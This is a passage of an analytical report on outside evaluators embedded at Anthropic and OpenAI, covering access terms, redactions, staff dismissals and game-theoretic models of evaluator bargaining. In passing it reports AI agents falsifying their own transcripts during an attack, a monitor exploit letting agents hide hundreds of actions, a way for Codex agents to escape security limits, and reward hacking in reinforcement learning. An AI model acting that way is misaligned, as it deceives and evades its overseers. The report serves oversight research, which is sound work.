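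The last exclusion is the most likely to affect an assessment, because a model's design can influence how well anyone can monitor its reasoning. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. If architectural details matter enough, it intends to share them after an internal review. METR also keeps the embedded team's work from its other staff, even those working with Anthropic on different projects.

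Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that METR may publicly state whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Only METR has these terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a system of three tiers:

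| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third, METR only | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. SecureBio does not allow developers to redact its results to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. But if Anthropic can decline to approve the report, it can keep an unfavourable finding from readers without redacting anything.

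Anthropic justifies the lowest tier as a trial period in which a new evaluator learns how Anthropic's models work and the two build a relationship. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. Limiting access during a trial period makes sense, because a new evaluator might mishandle secrets. The trial period is a weaker reason for requiring approval of the whole report, since Anthropic could protect the same secrets with the power to redact that it has in the second tier.

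### The first findings from Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how the redaction terms worked in practice. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, which matters for safety because faster research could leave less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour.

METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable reason for secrecy, and it arguably benefits safety if it slows a race between companies. But almost any good evidence about how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a competitor do the same, so this reason applied to much of what readers would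 want to see on the subject.

The cuts were a particular problem because much of the missing evidence was ambiguous. METR reports that this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers lose little by trusting an evaluator's summary of clear evidence, but when experts could reasonably disagree, readers need to see the evidence to judge whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

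Anthropic could also redact more than the October announcement suggested. It had promised to limit redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report. The assessment may have had separate terms.

METR's right to disclose the redactions was still valuable. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Without the table, readers might have assumed that METR had no evidence beyond what it published.

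### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators for the first phase of its programme, and it offered them different things. IT Pro quotes OpenAI as saying that this access would help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has the most detailed terms. It will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from the announcement:

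1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

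The rule on staff interviews is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a monitor's warning, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for the warning and the response in OpenAI's records. If OpenAI declines and the records are missing, Apollo can report that it asked for an attestation and did not get one, and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

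A careful evaluator would look for a second source anyway, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But asking OpenAI to confirm a statement tells OpenAI that somebody made it, and a manager may be able to guess who. An employee with damaging information might therefore keep quiet, unless they expect Apollo to find the proof elsewhere.

Evaluators may find it hard to get the proof elsewhere. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's people may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors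 can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, but it can also reward cheating that looks like success. METR will be able to sample versions of the model from different stages of training, records of what they did, and the records of OpenAI's monitors. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of the monitors, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

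OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted to survey misaligned behaviour broadly and, ideally, to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. A single large training run is a sensible place to start, but METR will learn little from it about misconduct in other runs or after a model goes into use. California sued OpenAI the week the agreements became public, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

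Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious limit because a company may use a model internally for months before customers see it. The two also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would learn how test results influence release decisions.

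Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will monitor training runs and help fix unwanted behaviour. Its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence about them, so the table doesn't include Goodfire.

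| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, under a pledge of ongoing access | Six people for four months | A first phase limited to one training run | Six weeks, with about eight more intended |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about covert subversion | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
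| Access | Internal tools close to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Model versions, activity records and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents |
| Payment and resources | No fee, but free model use | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | No fee, but free model use | OpenAI supplies tools and computing |
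| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories, as announced; any non-public information in the November report | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information; no public results on internal-only models |
| Right to discuss cuts | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain their effect on its conclusions | Evaluators can disclose major cuts | Evaluators can disclose major cuts |
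| Staff | Can share information as with a colleague | Pre-approved; publication needs attestation or independent proof | None listed among the access OpenAI described | Pre-approved researchers |

The payment entries for METR rely on the general policy stated on its *Featured Research* page. The redaction entries for OpenAI's agreements with METR and Transluce rely on OpenAI's general statements about its practice.

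Altman promised to match Amodei's pledge, and OpenAI's agreements cover the third of the pledge's three jobs fairly well. Apollo and METR will both examine training. Apollo will also look for attempted subversion in OpenAI's internal use of its models, so it may uncover incidents. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments.

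Mother Jones objects to OpenAI's power over the evaluators and to their limited access. In many cases OpenAI can approve each member of a team, and it can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. It also negotiated different terms with each evaluator. Some variation is natural when the tasks differ, but it makes the terms hard to compare, and one organisation may accept a restriction without knowing that another persuaded OpenAI to drop it. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but readers can check most of the magazine's criticisms against the published terms.

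OpenAI defends its terms by saying that nobody has yet agreed on standards for embedded evaluation. It described the agreements as a first phase and expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that the company was giving access to the tools and models most important for judging "key, relevant and timely safety claims". This is a plausible defence of the pilots, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access in September. A test of the defence will come in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin their second assessment with broader access.

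### Can six people cover a company?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed Anthropic's agreement with METR, but argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that evaluators with this access have as much to read as an employee does, so a small team that also designs its own tests will have to leave some internal reports unreviewed. He would treat METR's findings as pilot results and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models improve.

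Whether six are enough depends on what they are looking for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alder has 10,000 logs of Heron's work inside the company, and evaluators have time to read 300 chosen at random. If Heron cheats in 1% of the logs, they will almost certainly notice:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If Heron switched off a monitor in just one log, the chance that the sample includes that log is 300 in 10,000, or 3%. A small team can find a common problem by sampling, provided Alder lets it choose the sample. To find a rare one, it needs a good search method or a tip from someone who knows where to look, which is a practical reason to let evaluators talk freely to staff.

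AI tools let a small team search far more material, but they can misjudge it, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. Small teams have still found real flaws. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned behaviour and found new vulnerabilities, in work METR published on 22 October. A single METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March. Krell's objection therefore applies mainly to reassuring findings. METR could also afford a larger team, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

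Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks. Krell replies that those banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and practices that have been scrutinized for decades. SE Gyges adds that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there, which a bank can't do to its regulator. Anthropic has admitted that the comparison is imperfect. Sending METR away after a critical report would embarrass the company, which offers some protection, but much less than a legal power to inspect would.

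### Evaluators with other ties

Before naming METR, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator in September. It had not yet settled what Faculty could examine or how it would report. The planned work includes testing models, attacking their safeguards and checking whether they behave as intended.

Critics object that Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may well not depend on Anthropic, but it could still have a commercial reason to avoid a damaging report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, which makes independence and transparency "critical". Faculty could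 publish the value of Accenture's dealings with Anthropic and keep the evaluation staff separate from the people who manage those dealings. It would also need more freedom to publish, since Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR have more limited publication rights.

Goodfire has a different kind of tie to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down an offer of that size is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire is still assessing a company that has been interested in buying it and might be again.

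METR's ties are mostly personal. SE Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but they remain. They matter more when Anthropic removes most of the key evidence from a report, because readers then have little besides METR's judgement to rely on.

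### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers before it announced the November agreements. Mowshowitz says all three were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and were dismissed ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the attack. Two of the three link their dismissal to their contact with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

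The three have also criticised the agreements. Mikita Balesni recalls that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio.

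The researchers' main complaint, that the access falls well short of an employee's, is correct on the published terms. However, people who have just lost their jobs may judge a former employer's motives harshly, and a company has a legitimate interest in stopping staff from sharing secrets without permission.

The dismissals may also affect the evaluations, even if OpenAI had good reason for them. Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs for sharing information with outsiders will be more cautious when an evaluator asks an awkward question. Apollo is particularly exposed because its people must already speak to approved staff and ask OpenAI to attest to what they hear. OpenAI could reduce the risk by telling employees in writing what they may share with an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Anthropic at least gave its staff a rule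 they can follow, which is to treat METR's team like colleagues except on a few listed subjects.

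## Should evaluators and researchers take part on a developer's terms?

Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, although the terms gave them much less than the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised. They could have refused and said why, or tested OpenAI's public models without asking.

### What evaluators can do from inside

An evaluator working inside a company can learn things that other outsiders can't. METR could not have discovered through the API that some agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified their own transcripts. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's November report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but according to NPR, the report still raised concern about how close the top companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. NPR also reports that some people in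 the field are now calling for regulation of the practice.

Evaluators can also get faults fixed. When the researchers from METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, they found an exploit that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to escape their security limits and act with the user's full permissions. OpenAI told the researchers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

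Uninvited researchers seem to have had a worse reception. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, describe security researchers who found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and who said that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. But executives may not act on employees' warnings either. Two employees told Frenkel and colleagues that they had warned executives about poor monitoring of model tests months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible.

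Another reason to take part is that AI evaluation is immature and evaluators need practice on real systems. Anka Reuel, a PhD candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that people haven't yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote afterwards that the AI agents he had used to analyse the evidence often produced work that was "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". Mother Jones rightly cites this as a reason to doubt the investigation, but evaluators could hardly have learned how badly these tools perform on such a large body of evidence without trying them on one.

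Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) supports taking part, calling embedded evaluation "a good first step", but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight when making decisions. Apollo signed a deal with OpenAI about seven weeks later. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo described its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal.

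### What the critics want

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, are among the best-informed critics of the November terms. Mowshowitz quotes them under a heading that sums up their view of the conditions, in his word, as "unacceptable". According to him, they explain that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

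Korbak, Wang and Balesni do not oppose embedded evaluation. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter they wrote the week after their dismissal, urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors. They counted the Hugging Face investigation and that summer's work with auditors among their proudest achievements, and feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end or narrow its work with METR. Korbak objected to the November terms because he thought embedded auditing achieves its aims only if auditors get an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Balesni was a founding member of Apollo, one of the organisations that signed.

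These arguments support holding out for better terms, but they don't settle what an evaluator should do if OpenAI won't improve its offer. Neither the three researchers nor Mother Jones tells evaluators to refuse it. Mowshowitz also thinks the terms are inadequate, but would rather have the four agreements than nothing.

### What an evaluator gives up

A developer benefits from an evaluator's reputation as soon as it announces the agreement, which may be months before the evaluator reports anything. IT Pro reported that OpenAI's announcement said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord. If Apollo later reports that it could not assess one of OpenAI's claims, probably fewer people will notice than saw the announcement. Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI and the evaluators call the work a "collaboration", which makes an assessor sound like a partner.

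Confidentiality terms can prevent evaluators from publishing what they find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract under which an evaluator cannot publish confidential information without the developer's consent. After the summer's review of its monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted, though they said they expected more openness in future.

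The public loses less from this silence than it may seem, because METR and Redwood would not have found the exploit if they had stayed away. The silence does real harm if the contract stops an evaluator from publishing something it could have found on its own, or if readers take a lack of reported problems as a sign that there are none.

An evaluator may also come to depend on being invited back. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* draws on Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might end their access, even when nobody censors them. METR has admitted to a related worry about its report on the Hugging Face attack.

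Finally, the developer gets skilled help, often for free. OpenAI acknowledges that outside assessors protect it against confirming its own beliefs. METR charges no fee, so when its staff find a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI gets work it would otherwise have to pay for. If METR charged, it would depend on OpenAI's money. Because the public also gains from safer systems, the fact that the help is free is a poor reason to refuse, but it does justify asking for something in return, such as the right to publish.

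A calculation with invented numbers shows why publication rights can decide the matter. An evaluator has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw, the developer fixes 80% of the flaws it hears about, and each fix is worth 10 points to the public. The expected benefit of taking part is:

0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4 points

In the other 70% of cases the evaluator finds nothing, and readers become more confident than they should be. If the report explains what the evaluator could not see, this false confidence might do the public 1 point of harm. Taking part is then worth 2.4 − (0.7 × 1) = 1.7 points. If the evaluator has the same access but the contract forbids that explanation, and the harm is 5 points, taking part is worth 2.4 − (0.7 × 5) = −1.1 points, and the public would have been better off if the evaluator had refused.

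### Why refusing alone fails

An evaluator that asks for better terms has to consider whether the developer will go to someone else. Suppose a developer, Alder, asks two evaluators, Cedar and Elm, to test its model Heron. Each evaluator can insist on freedom to publish, or yield and let Alder control what the evaluator publishes. The illustrative payoffs below combine access, influence and reputation, with Cedar's given first.

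| | Elm insists | Elm yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Cedar insists** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Cedar yields** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Elm insists, Cedar gets 3 by insisting too, but 4 by yielding, because it then has Alder's access to itself. If Elm yields, Cedar gets 0 by insisting and 2 by yielding. Whatever Elm does, Cedar does better by yielding, and the same is true of Elm. Both therefore yield and get 2, although both would get 3 if both insisted. If Cedar alone refuses on principle, it gets 0 instead of 2, and Alder uses Elm.

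Shared public conditions can change this if evaluators lose enough reputation by breaking them. Suppose both evaluators have publicly promised to insist. If breaking the promise loses an evaluator more than 2 points, each does better by insisting whatever the other does. If the loss is between 1 and 2 points, insisting is better only if the other evaluator is likely enough to insist too. For a loss of 1.5 points, let *p* be the probability that Elm insists. Cedar then expects 3*p* from insisting and 2.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) from yielding, so it should insist if *p* is above 50%. A public promise helps here partly because each evaluator can better predict what the other will do.

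The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum is weaker than such a promise. It calls on companies to offer access equivalent to that of their own highly privileged employees, but its signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, did not promise to refuse anything less. One of them was Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive. Two months later Transluce agreed to an assessment that, as it said at the start, did not offer employee-level access, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Transluce broke no promise by agreeing to this.

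A respected evaluator may not need a pact. Suppose Alder's customers trust only Cedar, so Alder would rather accept Cedar's terms than do without it. If Cedar insists and Elm yields, Cedar now gets 3 instead of 0. Elm's payoffs haven't changed, so it still yields. Cedar expects this and insists, because 3 is better than the 2 it would get by yielding. Cedar then publishes freely and Elm does not. This looks much like Anthropic's tiers, in which METR can publish without approval and SecureBio can't, although Anthropic explains the difference as a trial period for new evaluators. A respected evaluator can therefore win good terms for itself without improving anyone else's. It would help the others more by publishing its contract, so that they could ask for the same clauses.

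The game exaggerates how easily one evaluator can replace another. OpenAI chose four organisations for different jobs, so if Apollo had refused, Goodfire could not simply have taken over its work. The game also assumes that evaluators refuse silently. If Cedar explained publicly why it had refused, readers might trust Elm's report less, which would give Alder a reason to improve its offer.

### Testing without permission

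Researchers can also test a model without an agreement with its developer. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel call only this kind of work "third-party" and call research under contract "second-party". By that definition, none of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators is a third party.

Uninvited researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, so Shayne Longpre and colleagues called in 2024 for a safe harbour, meaning protection for evaluators who test models in good faith. The following year, 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields proposed a fuller system, which Longpre and Appel summarise. Developers' terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a broad reading of them can deter honest research. Under the proposal, developers would therefore promise not to take legal action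 unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the company's rules for testers.

Researchers would file standard reports in which they identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and state which policy it violates. If the flaw lies in a model's answers, they should also state how often the bad answer appears. Developers would accept anonymous reports and offer rewards for flaws in safety as well as security. A new coordination centre would pass each report to every company affected and, after a delay, to the public.

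The centre would be useful because the same flaw often appears in several companies' models. If Cedar finds a flaw in Heron while under a confidentiality agreement with Alder, it may be unable to warn Birch, whose model has the same flaw. An uninvited researcher isn't bound by such an agreement and can warn both companies.

Even under the proposed safe harbour, the developer would write the rules that researchers have to follow. A promise not to sue also doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account, so researchers would need a separate promise about that.

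OpenAI now accepts uninvited reports on its own terms. Under its vulnerability policy, it aims to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days and asks researchers not to publicise the details while it works on a fix. That request is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it asks researchers to stay silent for a long time if the fix is slow. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI has also created a separate public channel for safety problems that ordinary bug-reporting schemes tend to miss, such as hidden instructions on a web page that hijack an AI agent.

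OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes that give outside researchers access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* checked the published terms in December 2025 and found that both programmes supported single projects, after which researchers had to reapply. Neither company disclosed what these researchers were allowed to publish.

Testing without permission mostly shows how a product behaves once it is on sale. No uninvited researcher could have studied the July attack from OpenAI's own records, or examined a model during training. But it gives evaluators an alternative when they negotiate. Suppose that, in the original game, a good safe harbour makes outside testing worth 2.5 points to an evaluator that refuses Alder's terms while the other accepts. If Cedar expects Elm to accept, it should now refuse, because refusing is worth 2.5 points and accepting is worth 2. If it expects Elm to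 refuse, it should still accept, because accepting is worth 4 points and refusing is worth 3. One evaluator will probably work inside while the other tests from outside, where Alder cannot edit its report.

### What did taking part bring African evaluators?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines whether people who join an evaluation gain any control over it. The paper covers twelve African projects from November 2022 to December 2025 and the three joint tests that the international network of state AI institutes has published. To choose the projects, the researchers studied 47 of more than 200 sources in detail. Ten projects tested models or benchmarks, and the other two reviewed existing evaluations or research.

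The paper's framework has four dimensions: power, access, adequacy and independence. It divides power into control over an evaluation's design and control over the resources needed to run it. Three researchers each used public documents to code every project separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. For the joint tests, they made 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise it took part in. They recorded credit separately, so being named as a co-author did not raise an institute's rating for independence.

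Kenya is the only African member of the network. In the February 2025 exercise, its institute annotated models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the July exercise, which tested AI agents, Kenya also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. The table applies the framework to that exercise.

| Dimension | What it asks | Kenya in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
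| Power over design | Who chooses the harms, tasks and scoring? | Kenya wrote new tasks but did not lead any part of the exercise or set the scoring |
| Power over resources | Who controls computing, data, money and models? | Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform |
| Access | On what terms, and for how long? | Through the lead institute, with no published terms on duration or renewal |
| Adequacy | Is the test rigorous and suited to local conditions? | Regional risks were included, but automatic scoring was among the least reliable in Kiswahili |
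| Independence | Can the participant publish, repeat and continue the test? | Kenyan staff were co-authors, but the record shows no right to rerun the test |

France, South Korea and Australia also contributed substantially to the design of the July exercise without leading it, and all three ran models. As far as the record shows, Kenya did not run any. National wealth doesn't fully explain the difference, because Canada has no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises either.

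Similarly, African researchers who controlled the design but not the resources never scored above "partial" for independence. For example, the research community Masakhane designed Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, and tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on it through commercial interfaces. OpenAI provided free credits, and several co-authors worked there. The only two projects that scored "high" were a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in tweets. Both teams controlled their design and resources.

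This result follows partly from the definitions, as the paper acknowledges. The paper counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so a team without its own resources was bound to score lower. It also codes a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, but a technology company's free credits as only partly under its control. That distinction makes sense while a grant lasts, but when its grant ends, Sunbird will depend on a donor's decision much as Masakhane depends on OpenAI's.

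Public documents can't show what happened in the negotiations. A report may leave out work that a participant did, and Kenya and Canada may have agreed to specialise in translation and analysis because it suited them. The twelve projects are not a representative sample. The two sets of evidence also overlap, because Kenya's work in two of the joint tests counts as two of the twelve projects.

The paper therefore supports the view that taking part did not by itself give participants control in these cases, but it can't show that Kenya would have done better to refuse. Kenya's tasks added fraud risks from its region to an international test, and its staff learned from the work. An evaluator in a similar position could accept on condition that its role grows. The paper suggests that each participant should get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the exercise, and keep the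 right to use the datasets and tools it helped build.

The same questions apply to richer evaluators, and the researchers plan to extend the framework to them. METR will set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI controls the models, the records and how long the access lasts. Under this framework METR would probably rate no higher than "partial" for that assessment.

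### When to accept, and when to leave

Before signing, an evaluator should list the evidence it would need to judge each claim and get the developer's written agreement to supply it. The contract should let the evaluator publish its conclusions without approval, say which requests the developer refused, and explain its reasons if it leaves early. The right to explain an early exit has to be in the contract from the start, because confidentiality duties normally outlast the work. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter usefully adds that evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board without going through management, and that redaction should have a time limit. To protect its reputation, an evaluator could also require the developer not to cite the assessment as evidence of safety until the report is published.

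If the developer rejects some of these conditions, the evaluator can still take part, provided it may tell readers which conditions were not met. If it may not, it should normally refuse, because readers could mistake a restricted assessment for a thorough one. An exception might be work that the evaluator openly describes as private help for the developer, as long as neither presents it as independent evidence.

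The evaluator's report should disclose who chose the scope, any fees or free computing, and any personal ties to the developer's staff. It should list the evidence the evaluator asked for and did not get, and separate the fixes the evaluator has checked from those the developer only says it has made.

An evaluator should set a date, perhaps halfway through the work, to decide whether it can still answer its main questions. If it can answer some of them, it should usually stay and report the others as unassessed. It should leave if the developer has withheld the evidence needed to answer any of them, punishes staff for cooperating within the agreed rules, or stops the evaluator from describing the gaps.

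Apollo may soon face this decision. In early December 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the entire scope of the evaluation. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks continued. He said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae reports that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. The research group Nightingale thinks Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

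If Meinke is right, Apollo may be able to judge whether that part of training rewarded subversion, but it could hardly tell whether models attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally. Apollo doesn't need to leave yet. It could ask in writing for specific records of internal use, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a procedure for resolving disputes. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo should publish the request, as far as confidentiality allows, and mark the claim about internal use as unassessed.

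## Why do developers decline outside testing, and what does refusal show?

Developers can turn down evaluators too. In September 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI a chance to test it first. A refusal like this makes people suspect that the developer is hiding something. Economists who study voluntary disclosure have found that whether this suspicion is justified depends mostly on what else could explain the refusal.

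### Why silence can amount to a confession

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that nearly all sellers who can prove the quality of their goods at no cost will do so, even if the proof is unflattering. To see why, suppose the safety of developers' models is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each developer knows its own score, and customers and ministers value a developer at the score they expect it to have.

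If every developer stays silent, observers can only assume that each one has the average score, 50. A developer with a score of 70 would gain 20 points by taking a public test, so everyone above 50 takes one. The remaining silent developers score between 0 and 50, and observers now assume they score 25. Everyone above 25 then has a reason to be tested, which lowers the assumed score to 12.5. This continues until observers assume that a silent developer scores 0, when only the few worst developers have not published their results.

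This argument depends on strong assumptions. The test has to be accurate, and the developer must be unable to fake it or hide a bad result among several good ones. A higher score must always be better for business, which isn't obvious in AI, where proof that a model is dangerously good at hacking may attract buyers. Above all, observers must know that the developer could have been tested, notice that it wasn't, and treat it worse as a result.

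### When testing is expensive

Boyan Jovanovic added a cost of disclosure in 1982. For an AI developer, this might include engineers' time, a delayed launch and the risk that an evaluator leaks its secrets. Let the cost be 10 points, and let *t* be the score at which a developer gains nothing either way. Everyone below *t* stays silent, so observers value silence at *t*/2. A developer at *t* gets *t* − 10 if it takes the test:

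*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20

Developers below 20 stay silent, and observers value them at 10. A silent developer that says the test costs too much may be telling the truth and still be revealing that it is below 20, because a developer with a better model would have found the test worth paying for.

That inference is unfair to a developer with unusually high costs. Suppose testing costs a small company 40 points, while nearly everyone else pays 10. Observers still value a silent developer at about 10, so the small company will stay silent unless its score is above 50. Observers who don't know about its costs will then value it at about 10 when it may deserve 45.

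### When some developers have no choice

In 1985 Ronald Dye considered sellers who stay silent because they have nothing to disclose, and whom buyers can't tell apart from sellers hiding bad news. The same reasoning applies if a government bars some developers from outside testing for reasons unrelated to their models.

Take 1,000 developers, and suppose testing is free but a government bars 100 of them. These 100 have an average score of 50. Of the other 900, those below *t* choose silence. There are 9*t* of them, with an average of *t*/2. Observers can't separate the two groups, so they value all silent developers at the combined average. A free developer at *t* must be indifferent between that average and its own score:

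(100 × 50 + 9*t* × *t*/2) / (100 + 9*t*) = *t*

This simplifies to 4.5*t*² + 100*t* − 5,000 = 0, which gives *t* ≈ 24. If the government bars 500 developers, the equation becomes:

(500 × 50 + 5*t* × *t*/2) / (500 + 5*t*) = *t*

The solution is *t* ≈ 41. In general, if the government bars a share *p* of developers, silence is worth 100 × √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

| Invented situation | Value of silence | Free developers who stay silent | Share of silent developers with no choice |
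|---|---|---|---|
| Testing is free and open to all | 0 | Almost none | Not applicable |
| Testing costs 10 points | 10 | 200 of 1,000 | None |
| Testing is free, but a tenth cannot take part | 24 | 216 of 900 | 32% |
| Testing is free, but half cannot take part | 41 | 207 of 500 | 71% |

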